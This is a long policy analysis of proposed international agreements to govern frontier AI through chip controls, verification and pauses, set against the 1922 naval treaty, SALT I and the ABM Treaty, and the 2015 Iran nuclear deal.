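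Members could keep buying chips in bulk and would receive any training, infrastructure and joint projects the agency offered. Outsiders would get no large shipments, but could regain access by complying. Belfield expects this to be effective because AI chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He also expects members to enforce the rule out of self-interest, since they would not want a "compute haven" to attract developers with lax rules.

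Belfield divides the work into four phases. In the first, governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. In the second, they would establish who was responsible for a chip at every point and audit a random sample. In the third, they would require security features in the chips, such as a way to check their location. In the fourth, they would withhold chips from states that stayed outside the International AI Agency.

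The order of these phases is a weakness if the aim is a bargain. The first three would tighten existing American-led export controls, which would be useful to Washington whether or not an agreement followed. The offer of access in exchange for safety comes only at the end. Belfield presents this as an advantage, because policymakers can strengthen the controls now and decide later what to do with them. But a country subject to the controls would see them tighten for years while it waited for an offer that might never come. The Soviets had a similar objection to the stages of the Baruch Plan.

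Belfield proposes a deal with adversaries as the last step of a separate scheme, not as part of the Secure Chips Agreement. In this scheme, the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would form a partnership to build frontier models together. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, invest more if it succeeded and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. They would make monitoring agreements with adversaries only after that. The partnership could share details of its planned training runs or edited results of its safety tests, so that China knew there was no secret project to fear. China would not become a partner, since Belfield thinks the danger of espionage would be unacceptable.

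### What the allies would get

Belfield compares the partnership to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. That programme placed allies in three tiers according to how much they paid, and a country's tier affected how much technology it received and how soon it could get its aircraft. In the AI version, allies would share the cost of data centres, which might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would either use the finished model over a network or receive its weights for licensed companies to run. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting the allies.

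In theory the allies could demand more, because they have things the United States needs. Belfield imagines that they could pool Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity in a project of their own. He doubts they would do it, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for protection against China. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, and after the war the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb.

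Countries that are neither allies nor chipmakers have less to bargain with. Belfield mentions biodiversity agreements in which poorer countries offer their genetic resources in exchange for a share of the benefits, and suggests that AI training data might serve a similar purpose. He leaves open how much such countries could get for it. O'Keefe's proposal gives them a firmer claim, because it would oblige the leading states to contribute.

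### Chips compared with uranium

Both proposals assume that controlling chips can help control AI, as controlling uranium helps control nuclear weapons. In some ways chips are better suited to this than uranium. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the production of AI chips have between one and three. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the chips that ordinary people and businesses use.

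However, controlling the suppliers does not give control over the users. A nuclear reactor is large and has a single operator, and inspectors can measure the fuel that goes in and comes out. A data centre can rent its chips to thousands of customers, some of them abroad, who can use the same chips to train a weather model or a dangerous AI model. Both proposals therefore include monitoring the biggest cloud customers as well as the chips.

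The compute needed to train a dangerous model can also fall over time, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is less than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. It would be just as dangerous but well under the threshold for inspection. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models. That would keep the regulation light, but older capabilities would escape it once they needed less compute. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers could train models across scattered data centres.

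Some critics object that an "IAEA for AI" makes no sense because AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that training a model is a physical process, even though the finished model is intangible. In 2024, he estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government would find it very hard to hide a site that large.

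This is a good answer as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Unlike stolen enriched uranium, stolen model weights can be copied for anyone. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had the security to reliably stop organised cybercriminals or disloyal staff, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A country outside the agreement could also publish the weights of a powerful model. People who downloaded them would need far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it, so the export controls would do little to stop them.

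### When the benefit is also the danger

The NPT had a similar problem with Article IV, since a civil nuclear programme teaches people much of what they need to know to build a bomb. Article V dealt with an extreme case, the nuclear explosions that some people then hoped to use for peaceful purposes. The nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits available to everyone cheaply. Article I still forbade them to hand over the explosive device, so a country would have received the result of an explosion without controlling the bomb.

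An AI agreement could make the same distinction, which would ease O'Keefe's worry about states that leave with their share of the benefits. A departing country could keep much more of some possible benefits than of others.

| Benefit | What a country keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|
| Use of a model on the provider's servers | Nothing, once the provider cuts it off |
| Cash | Whatever it has already received |
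| Training for its engineers | Their skills |
| Reserved computing capacity | The chips, if they are on its own territory |
| Model weights | A working copy of the model |

The safest thing for the other members to offer is access to a model on someone else's servers. It is probably also the least attractive to a government that worries about dependence, because the provider could cut off access during an unrelated dispute. Chips and weights would make the recipient more independent, but they would also let it behave as North Korea did. The members could reduce this danger by handing over only models they would be willing to see stolen. Those models would be some way behind the frontier, and a country that can already download a free model of similar quality would have little reason to accept inspections in exchange.

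### A club of the powerful

Belfield accepts that people may criticise his agreement, as they have criticised the NPT, for unfairly dividing the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not. He expects resentment from big buyers of chips such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI.

He answers that a state that meets the standards can get the chips, so its status depends on its conduct, whereas under the NPT a country's class depends on whether it had exploded a bomb by 1967. He also argues that critics have to compare the agreement with the existing export controls, which affect the whole world and which he expected to last. An agreement would at least specify how countries could free themselves from those controls.

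O'Keefe's answer is to involve the weaker members in designing the agreement from the beginning. He also suggests formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the stronger members. On paper, both AI proposals are also more even-handed than the NPT. The United States would have to regulate its own developers to the same standard as everyone else, while the NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections.

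These answers address the rules better than their enforcement. Expulsion is a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips, but much less of one to the United States, which designs them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle cut off American companies, though Belfield's doubts about the allies' independence suggest that they would not. The proposals also have no counterpart to Article VI. The leading states promise to be careful and to share some of the proceeds, but not to give up their lead. Leaving that promise out may be more honest than making one they would not keep, but it also means that everything the weaker members receive would come from the stronger ones. If those benefits stopped, the weaker members would have less reason to stay than members of the NPT have, since the latter also rely on their neighbours' restraint.

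To guard against the problem behind the Article VI complaint, weaker states could insist that the agreement expire unless they renew it, and refuse to make it permanent in exchange for goals without deadlines. They could also make each of their obligations depend on a particular delivery, so that inspections would lapse if the promised computing capacity did not arrive. Neither AI proposal goes into this much detail about what happens when a leading state fails to deliver.

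### China as a member or a target

China refused to sign the NPT in 1968, calling it discriminatory, although the treaty recognised it as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. It joined in 1992. The NPT worked reasonably well without China for its first 22 years in force, because China already had the bomb and the treaty mainly concerned countries that did not. An AI agreement would be in a very different position, because China is the main competitor of the countries that would found it.

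O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join. He observes that China has shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe and is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, he writes, his agreement would be "seriously weakened" unless China were a member.

Belfield is more doubtful and thinks the International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the export controls and the risk of espionage. He still argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less antagonistic than the 2024 policy, which denied China all advanced chips, because China could get them by accepting verification. But Chinese buyers can now get Nvidia's H200 under licence without accepting verification, so the agreement would have to offer something better for China to accept inspections.

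In both designs, then, China begins as a target and might later become a member. However, the founders' leverage would probably be greatest at the beginning, when they would be least inclined to invite China in. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years or even decades away from self-sufficiency in chips, but he also expected that his institutions could take years or decades to build. If both estimates are right, the agreement could be ready at about the time China stopped needing the chips it offered. China would then gain little from joining except the other members' restraint, and the founders would have to offer it a say in the rules to persuade it to join.

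## Three deals between adversaries: battleships in 1922, missiles in 1972, Iran in 2015

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrains countries that never had a bomb. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to restrain two rivals that already have the technology, so agreements in which adversaries limited their own programmes are closer precedents. Three of them lasted long enough to be instructive: a naval treaty of 1922, a pair of missile agreements of 1972 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. The naval treaty, the missile-defence treaty and the Iran deal all broke down after a party openly left, and none of the agreements collapsed because one side caught the other cheating in secret.

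### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's naval budget had risen nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921 (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*), and Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building, scrap specific ships he named, and keep their fleets in fixed proportions.

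Five countries signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. The full text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits "capital ships", which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each eventually have 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits form the treaty's well-known 5:5:3 ratio. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States gave up 13 ships that it had planned or begun. It finished two of these as aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Japan did the same with two of its own, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

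Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. According to the historian Nakatani, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, obtained Article XIX in compensation. The article froze fortifications and naval bases on certain Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, though it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong but not for Singapore, and Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains.

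The freeze was the best kind of concession to trade, one that the receiver values a great deal and the giver values little. It mattered to Japan because a fleet that crosses the Pacific with nowhere to refuel or make repairs arrives weaker. If an American fleet of 10 lost 30 percent of its strength on the way, it would have only 7 to Japan's 6. That loss would be worth more to Japan than the extra tonnage it had asked for. The freeze took little from Hughes, who believed that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

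The 1922 treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others which ships it was replacing, when it laid down the new ones, and how large they were. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so foreign observers could count them, but they had to rely on the builder for the tonnage. The treaty was stricter about destruction. The owner of a condemned ship had six months to remove or destroy its guns, ammunition and other essential equipment, and eighteen months to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. A history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute finds that the powers scrapped their ships exactly as the text directed, and that finance ministers cut defence budgets.

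### Cruisers, and Japan's exit

The treaty capped smaller warships at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies soon wanted cruisers of exactly that size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticized the conference for creating a type of ship that every navy then needed, although nothing in the European navies' war experience had justified it. According to the naval historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, Japan led the design of heavy cruisers and intended them as substitutes for battleships.

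Negotiators in Geneva tried to limit cruisers in 1927 and failed. The British wanted many cruisers, the Japanese wanted a better ratio, and the Americans wanted to extend the 1922 ratio to cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 finally set limits. It allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller ships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make the lower figure easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have about 72 percent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935 before its share declined.

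That compromise barely won approval in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help, and six weeks after the approval a gunman shot him. He died of the wound several months later. Opponents of the treaties, led by a different Admiral Katō, Katō Kanji, gradually drove supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the smaller share in 1922 because Japan could not match American shipyards and would probably have ended up with much less than 60 percent without a treaty. He told colleagues that the ratio was to Japan's advantage because it constrained the Americans. As in the earlier worked example, Japan was better off in second place under the treaty than in second place after a race. But the ships that the Americans would otherwise have built were hypothetical, while the 5:3 ratio visibly put Japan behind. On the day Japan accepted it, Katō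 Kanji was in tears and shouting that war with America had begun. Because the ratio was published, he had a specific figure to campaign against for the next twelve years.

In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. Japan proposed a common upper limit for the three largest navies instead. Hull (1934) answered in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that nations should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments because their defensive needs differed. He had a point, since the United States and Britain had to defend more than one ocean, and a Japanese fleet of the same size would have dominated the western Pacific. But security can't be counted the way tonnage can. Japanese delegates walked out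 of a last conference in January 1936, and the treaty ended that December.

Japan might have left even if it had been offered parity earlier. It had already invaded Manchuria and quit the League of Nations. Governments in the 1930s had also started to see warship orders as a way to revive their economies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history. Britain and the United States did not try very hard to save the treaty, because both expected to win a new naval race.

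Costlow also argues that the treaty discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming, which gave Japan a tempting opportunity to attack in 1941. But he says that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made. If Congress was unwilling to pay for more ships anyway, the treaty is not much to blame for their absence.

Salib's claim that China would not accept permanent second place fits Japan in 1934 better than Japan in 1922. In 1922, Japan accepted a smaller share because its government expected to lose a race, received something valuable in return and could leave later. By 1934, the men in charge cared more about rank and would no longer accept it. A deal that gives a rival second place therefore depends on the rival's future leaders as well as its present ones.

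### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, one on offensive missiles and the other on the interceptors meant to shoot them down.

The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles froze for five years the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each could add submarine launchers, up to a total of 710 for the Americans and 950 for the Soviets, if it retired older launchers in exchange.

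The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no expiry date. It allowed each country two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviets chose to defend Moscow, while the Americans defended a missile field in North Dakota until they closed that site in 1976.

On offensive missiles, the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. This was a smaller concession than it seemed, because the Soviets were adding launchers quickly, the United States had no plans to build many more, and the agreement did not cover bombers, of which the Americans had far more. Many senators still disliked it. At the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union. The United States was also ahead in warheads, but the senators, like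 the Japanese admirals, objected to a treaty that gave their side the smaller number.

Both countries made the same concession on defence, each agreeing to leave most of its population exposed to the other's missiles. This was reasonable because offence was usually cheaper than defence. If one country builds 100 interceptors and each stops one warhead, the other can restore its position by adding 100 warheads. The first country then needs more interceptors, and both have spent money without becoming safer. Limiting defences removed one of the main reasons to keep adding warheads.

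The two sides checked compliance mostly by satellite. The agreements used the term "national technical means" of verification, which also covered other ways of monitoring from outside, such as intercepting the radio signals that missiles send during tests. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. A joint commission discussed complaints in private. The Soviet Union had refused to let inspectors search its territory in 1946, but American satellites were already passing over it in 1972, so it gave up little additional secrecy by allowing them to continue.

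This system caught the most important violation of the ABM Treaty. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted the violation, and they later dismantled the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute. Because the radar took so long to build, it had years to object before the radar would have made much military difference.

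Satellite images could show how many silos there were but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970, the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Interim Agreement did not limit MIRVs. By 1975, the United States had installed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. They carried 1,650 warheads, three times as many as single-warhead missiles would have carried in the same number of launchers.

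The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, and each proposed terms that favored itself. The Americans, who had already done much of their testing, proposed to ban tests and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have kept the Soviets from acquiring the technology. The Soviets, who had not yet tested a MIRV, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let them catch up.

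So the United States kept its lead, but only for a few years. The Soviets tested their first MIRVs in 1973, and their missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. They eventually deployed 308 SS-18s, as NATO called them, with up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all. In theory, that was enough to aim nearly three warheads at every American silo. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

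The United States would probably have been safer in 1980 if it had offered the Soviets terms on MIRVs in 1970 that they could accept. A lead is worth the most in a bargain before the other side catches up, which is also when the leader is least willing to trade it. An American government that keeps its best AI capability out of a deal may make the same mistake.

The second round of talks led to SALT II, signed in 1979, which dealt with part of the problem by setting equal totals for both countries and limiting missiles with MIRVs. The treaty counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, so neither side had to inspect the other's missiles to check. The Senate never approved the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, but both governments largely observed its limits for several years.

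The ABM Treaty lasted for three decades. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the United States needed defences against countries such as North Korea. No Russian violation forced the decision. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but Bush withdrew without asking the Senate, and a lawsuit by members of Congress failed.

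One day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The immediate damage was otherwise modest, because the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads only weeks earlier. Over time, Russia developed weapons meant to get past American defences, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several of them as a response to the withdrawal. Ending a limit on one kind of weapon had again affected which other weapons a rival built.

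### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 is the closest precedent for a deal that exchanges concessions for limits checked by inspectors. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions.

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactors commonly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent. The 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges, the level to which it could enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium.

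| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20 percent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least 1 year | About 10 years |

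Breakout time is the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Rough arithmetic shows why it changed so much. Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 "separative work units", and Iran's basic centrifuge did slightly less than one unit a year, so the 5,060 permitted machines would have needed about a year. Before the deal, Iran had roughly 10,000 machines running and a large stock of low-enriched uranium, for which about two-thirds of the work was already done. Those machines could have done the remaining 1,700 units or so in about two months. Limiting the centrifuges alone would have left Iran with that head start, so the deal also had to remove the stock.

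Iran had to act first. It put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the other parties lifted the nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran could sell oil more freely and regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad. Many foreign banks still avoided doing business with Iran because other American sanctions remained and the US government could not order a bank to take the risk. Iranian leaders complained that they were getting less than the deal had promised.

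The 2015 deal gave IAEA inspectors much more access than the ordinary rules of the NPT did. They monitored the enrichment plants continuously, tracked uranium from the mine onwards and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. If it objected to a visit to a suspicious site, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Twice in 2016 Iran had slightly too much heavy water, which some reactors use, and it sent the excess abroad.

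President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions over the next six months. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. These were real gaps. The deal restrained one part of Iran's military power, as the naval treaty had restrained one class of ship, and critics feared that Iran would spend the money it gained from the deal on the other parts. But withdrawing did nothing to close these gaps, and it ended American participation in a deal that inspectors said was working.

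Iran kept to the limits for about another year while the Europeans looked for a way to preserve its trade. They failed because few companies would risk losing access to the American market. From mid-2019, Iran exceeded the limits one after another, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By 2024, American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran also learned to build and run better centrifuges, and no later agreement could remove that knowledge.

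The deal had never been a treaty. President Barack Obama did not expect two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, and in March 2015, four months before it was concluded, 47 Republican senators publicly warned Iran that the next president could cancel it. When President Joe Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president, which Biden could not give. Ratification might have made withdrawal more embarrassing, but the history of the ABM Treaty suggests that a president could still have withdrawn.

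This is a commitment problem, meaning that one side could not credibly promise how it would behave in the future. As a result, the next deal requires larger concessions. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 10 to Iran, and in return it must give up something worth 6 that it cannot get back. If the relief is reliable, Iran gains 4 by signing. If Iran thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new president will cancel the relief before any arrives, the relief is worth only 5 on average, and Iran will refuse. The United States would then have to offer relief worth more than 12 for Iran to sign.

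Making concessions earlier would help, but the other side could then take them and leave the deal. The 2015 deal managed this risk fairly well by relying mainly on steps that each side could reverse. Iran took its centrifuges out of storage after the United States restored sanctions, so it did not lose its nuclear programme by trusting the Americans. The disadvantage was that Iran stopped limiting its programme after it lost sanctions relief. An AI deal that traded a pause in training for temporary access to computing power would work much the same way.

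The deal did have a strong penalty for Iranian violations. Under a UN Security Council resolution, any party that complained of serious non-performance could start a 30-day countdown, called "snapback". The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to stop the Soviets from using their veto to protect a violator. The Iran deal solved the same problem by setting up the vote so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

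Britain, France and Germany started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions in August 2025. The sanctions returned in late September, about three weeks before the power to restore them expired, but Russia and China refused to recognise their return. By then, few limits on Iran's nuclear programme were left to enforce. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

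Snapback could punish Iran, but the deal had no equivalent penalty for the United States. When the United States withdrew, Iran could respond only by resuming the activities it had given up. China would probably not accept such a one-sided arrangement, and would not need to, because it could impose its own penalties, such as withholding the rare metals that Western chipmakers use. Such penalties would make leaving an AI deal more damaging to the United States than leaving the Iran deal was, but a later administration could still leave. Chinese negotiators have good reason to worry about this, having watched two administrations disagree about Iran.

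### A détente built on AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) uses the Cold War to argue for a quick agreement with China. He wants AI arms control to be the basis of a new détente, like the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s.

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China, and suggests a remedy for each. The companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two governments would create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

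Ferguson thinks delay is dangerous because China is behind. He compares the present to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and argues that Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack. China might try to strike first, and Ferguson thinks the most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC. The United States would struggle to respond because it had used up many of its munitions in a war with Iran in 2026 and was spending more on interest payments than on defence.

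Ferguson recognises that the Cold War parallel is imperfect. He writes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on their strategic forces until they had caught up, whereas China needs to discuss limits now because it is still behind. This is the opposite of the condition under which SALT I became possible. His argument depends on whether a country that is behind would rather negotiate than catch up.

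The Washington Naval Treaty is better evidence for him than SALT. Japan signed it while behind and expecting to fall further behind. The ABM Treaty also gives him some support. In 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on missile defences. The Soviets became much more interested in limits after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, partly because they feared American technology. A weaker country may well prefer limits when it doubts it can keep up.

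In 1946, however, the Soviet Union was further behind than either of them and built its own bomb. The Baruch Plan would have left it with no bombs, while the naval treaty left Japan with 60 percent of the American battle fleet and a safer position at home. Ferguson does not specify what China would be allowed to keep, but he quotes Anthropic's hope that stricter export controls would give America about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. A freeze at 11 to 1 would be far harder for China to accept than 5 to 3 was for Japan, which eventually refused even that ratio. China also has more reason than Japan had to believe it can catch up.

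Fear of attack is a doubtful basis for an agreement as well. It might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also make foreign inspectors look like scouts for an attack, as they did to the Soviets in 1946. Satellites eased that problem for missile silos. Ferguson offers no comparable way to check what a model can do or who has a copy of it, so his proposal lacks the means of verification that made the 1972 agreements acceptable to both sides.

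Ferguson's non-proliferation regime is more promising than a general limit on AI, because neither government would have to accept second place. Both could keep their strongest models while trying to stop criminals and other states from getting them. Washington and Moscow had a similar shared interest in the NPT, even while adding to their own arsenals. The timing is awkward, though, because Anthropic estimated, in a figure Ferguson repeats, that open-source models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within six to 18 months. When the NPT opened for signature, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, only five countries had tested a bomb. An AI regime could not recall copies of existing models, so it would probably have to cover future ones.

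Ferguson also expects arms control to improve relations in general, but the historical evidence is against this. Costlow points out that Japan's defence planners began to treat war with the United States as inevitable at about the time they accepted the naval limits. The détente of the 1970s ended within the decade. Adversaries can still agree on limits without better relations. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the Moscow summit, and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty there even though Soviet ships used those harbours. The treaty then survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the hostility of the early 1980s, because each government still preferred it to a race in missile defences.

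## Proposals for a US-China deal to slow frontier AI

Ferguson left the terms of his proposed agreement largely open, but other writers have been more specific. Their most ambitious proposals would stop everyone from training stronger AI, perhaps for decades. The most modest would give the two governments little more than a phone line and a shared definition of danger.

### A halt with no end date

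Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted the strictest agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want governments to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

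The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the compute at which Belfield would begin to regulate. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which its inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would need no approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

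Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for those already owned. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for hidden chips using supply records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

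An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the 16-chip limit would make it hard for a small hidden group to break the ban. But they would need only about two weeks to reach 10²², so the limit would do little to stop people from skipping the approval process.

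Better training methods would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and the 16 chips would then need less than three weeks to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as about two years of typical progress.

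The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and governments would check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. The ban would close a gap in Belfield's threshold, but it would require governments to police what scientists work on.

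In return for accepting these limits, China would get a seat on the council beside the United States and an end to American progress at the frontier. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's disadvantages. Other countries might get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If it tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

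These penalties would be hard to withstand if both leading powers backed them, but no coalition that strong exists to punish China or the United States for refusing a deal. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to agree once they understand the danger, but concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding the more burdensome limits as political support grows.

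### A pause with a restart date

The draft agreement would last until the danger had passed, which would require, among other things, that researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years. *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what its authors think should happen, sets a date instead. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

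Each country's main benefit from Plan A is the other's restraint. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms control deal under which both could take their time over safety without worrying that the other would race ahead. The restart date should also make Plan A easier for China to accept than an indefinite halt, because China would not be promising to stay behind permanently.

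Gan examined whether a pause of this kind could last. In his model, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it slows down as it has less left to copy. But both countries keep installing compute during the pause, so a follower that began cheating in month 24 would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to respond, and deterring the follower would take more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to about 32 months, still far short of Plan A's 60. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would have to limit the growth of compute as well as training.

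Gan's model also counts against offering China chips in exchange for signing a deal, because the chips would make its promise harder to rely on. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Threatening China if it refuses

A Chinese government that expected to win the race would have little reason to accept either plan. In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Salib argued that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, because China will not sign one that keeps it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had called for collaboration without proposing this threat, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's o1.

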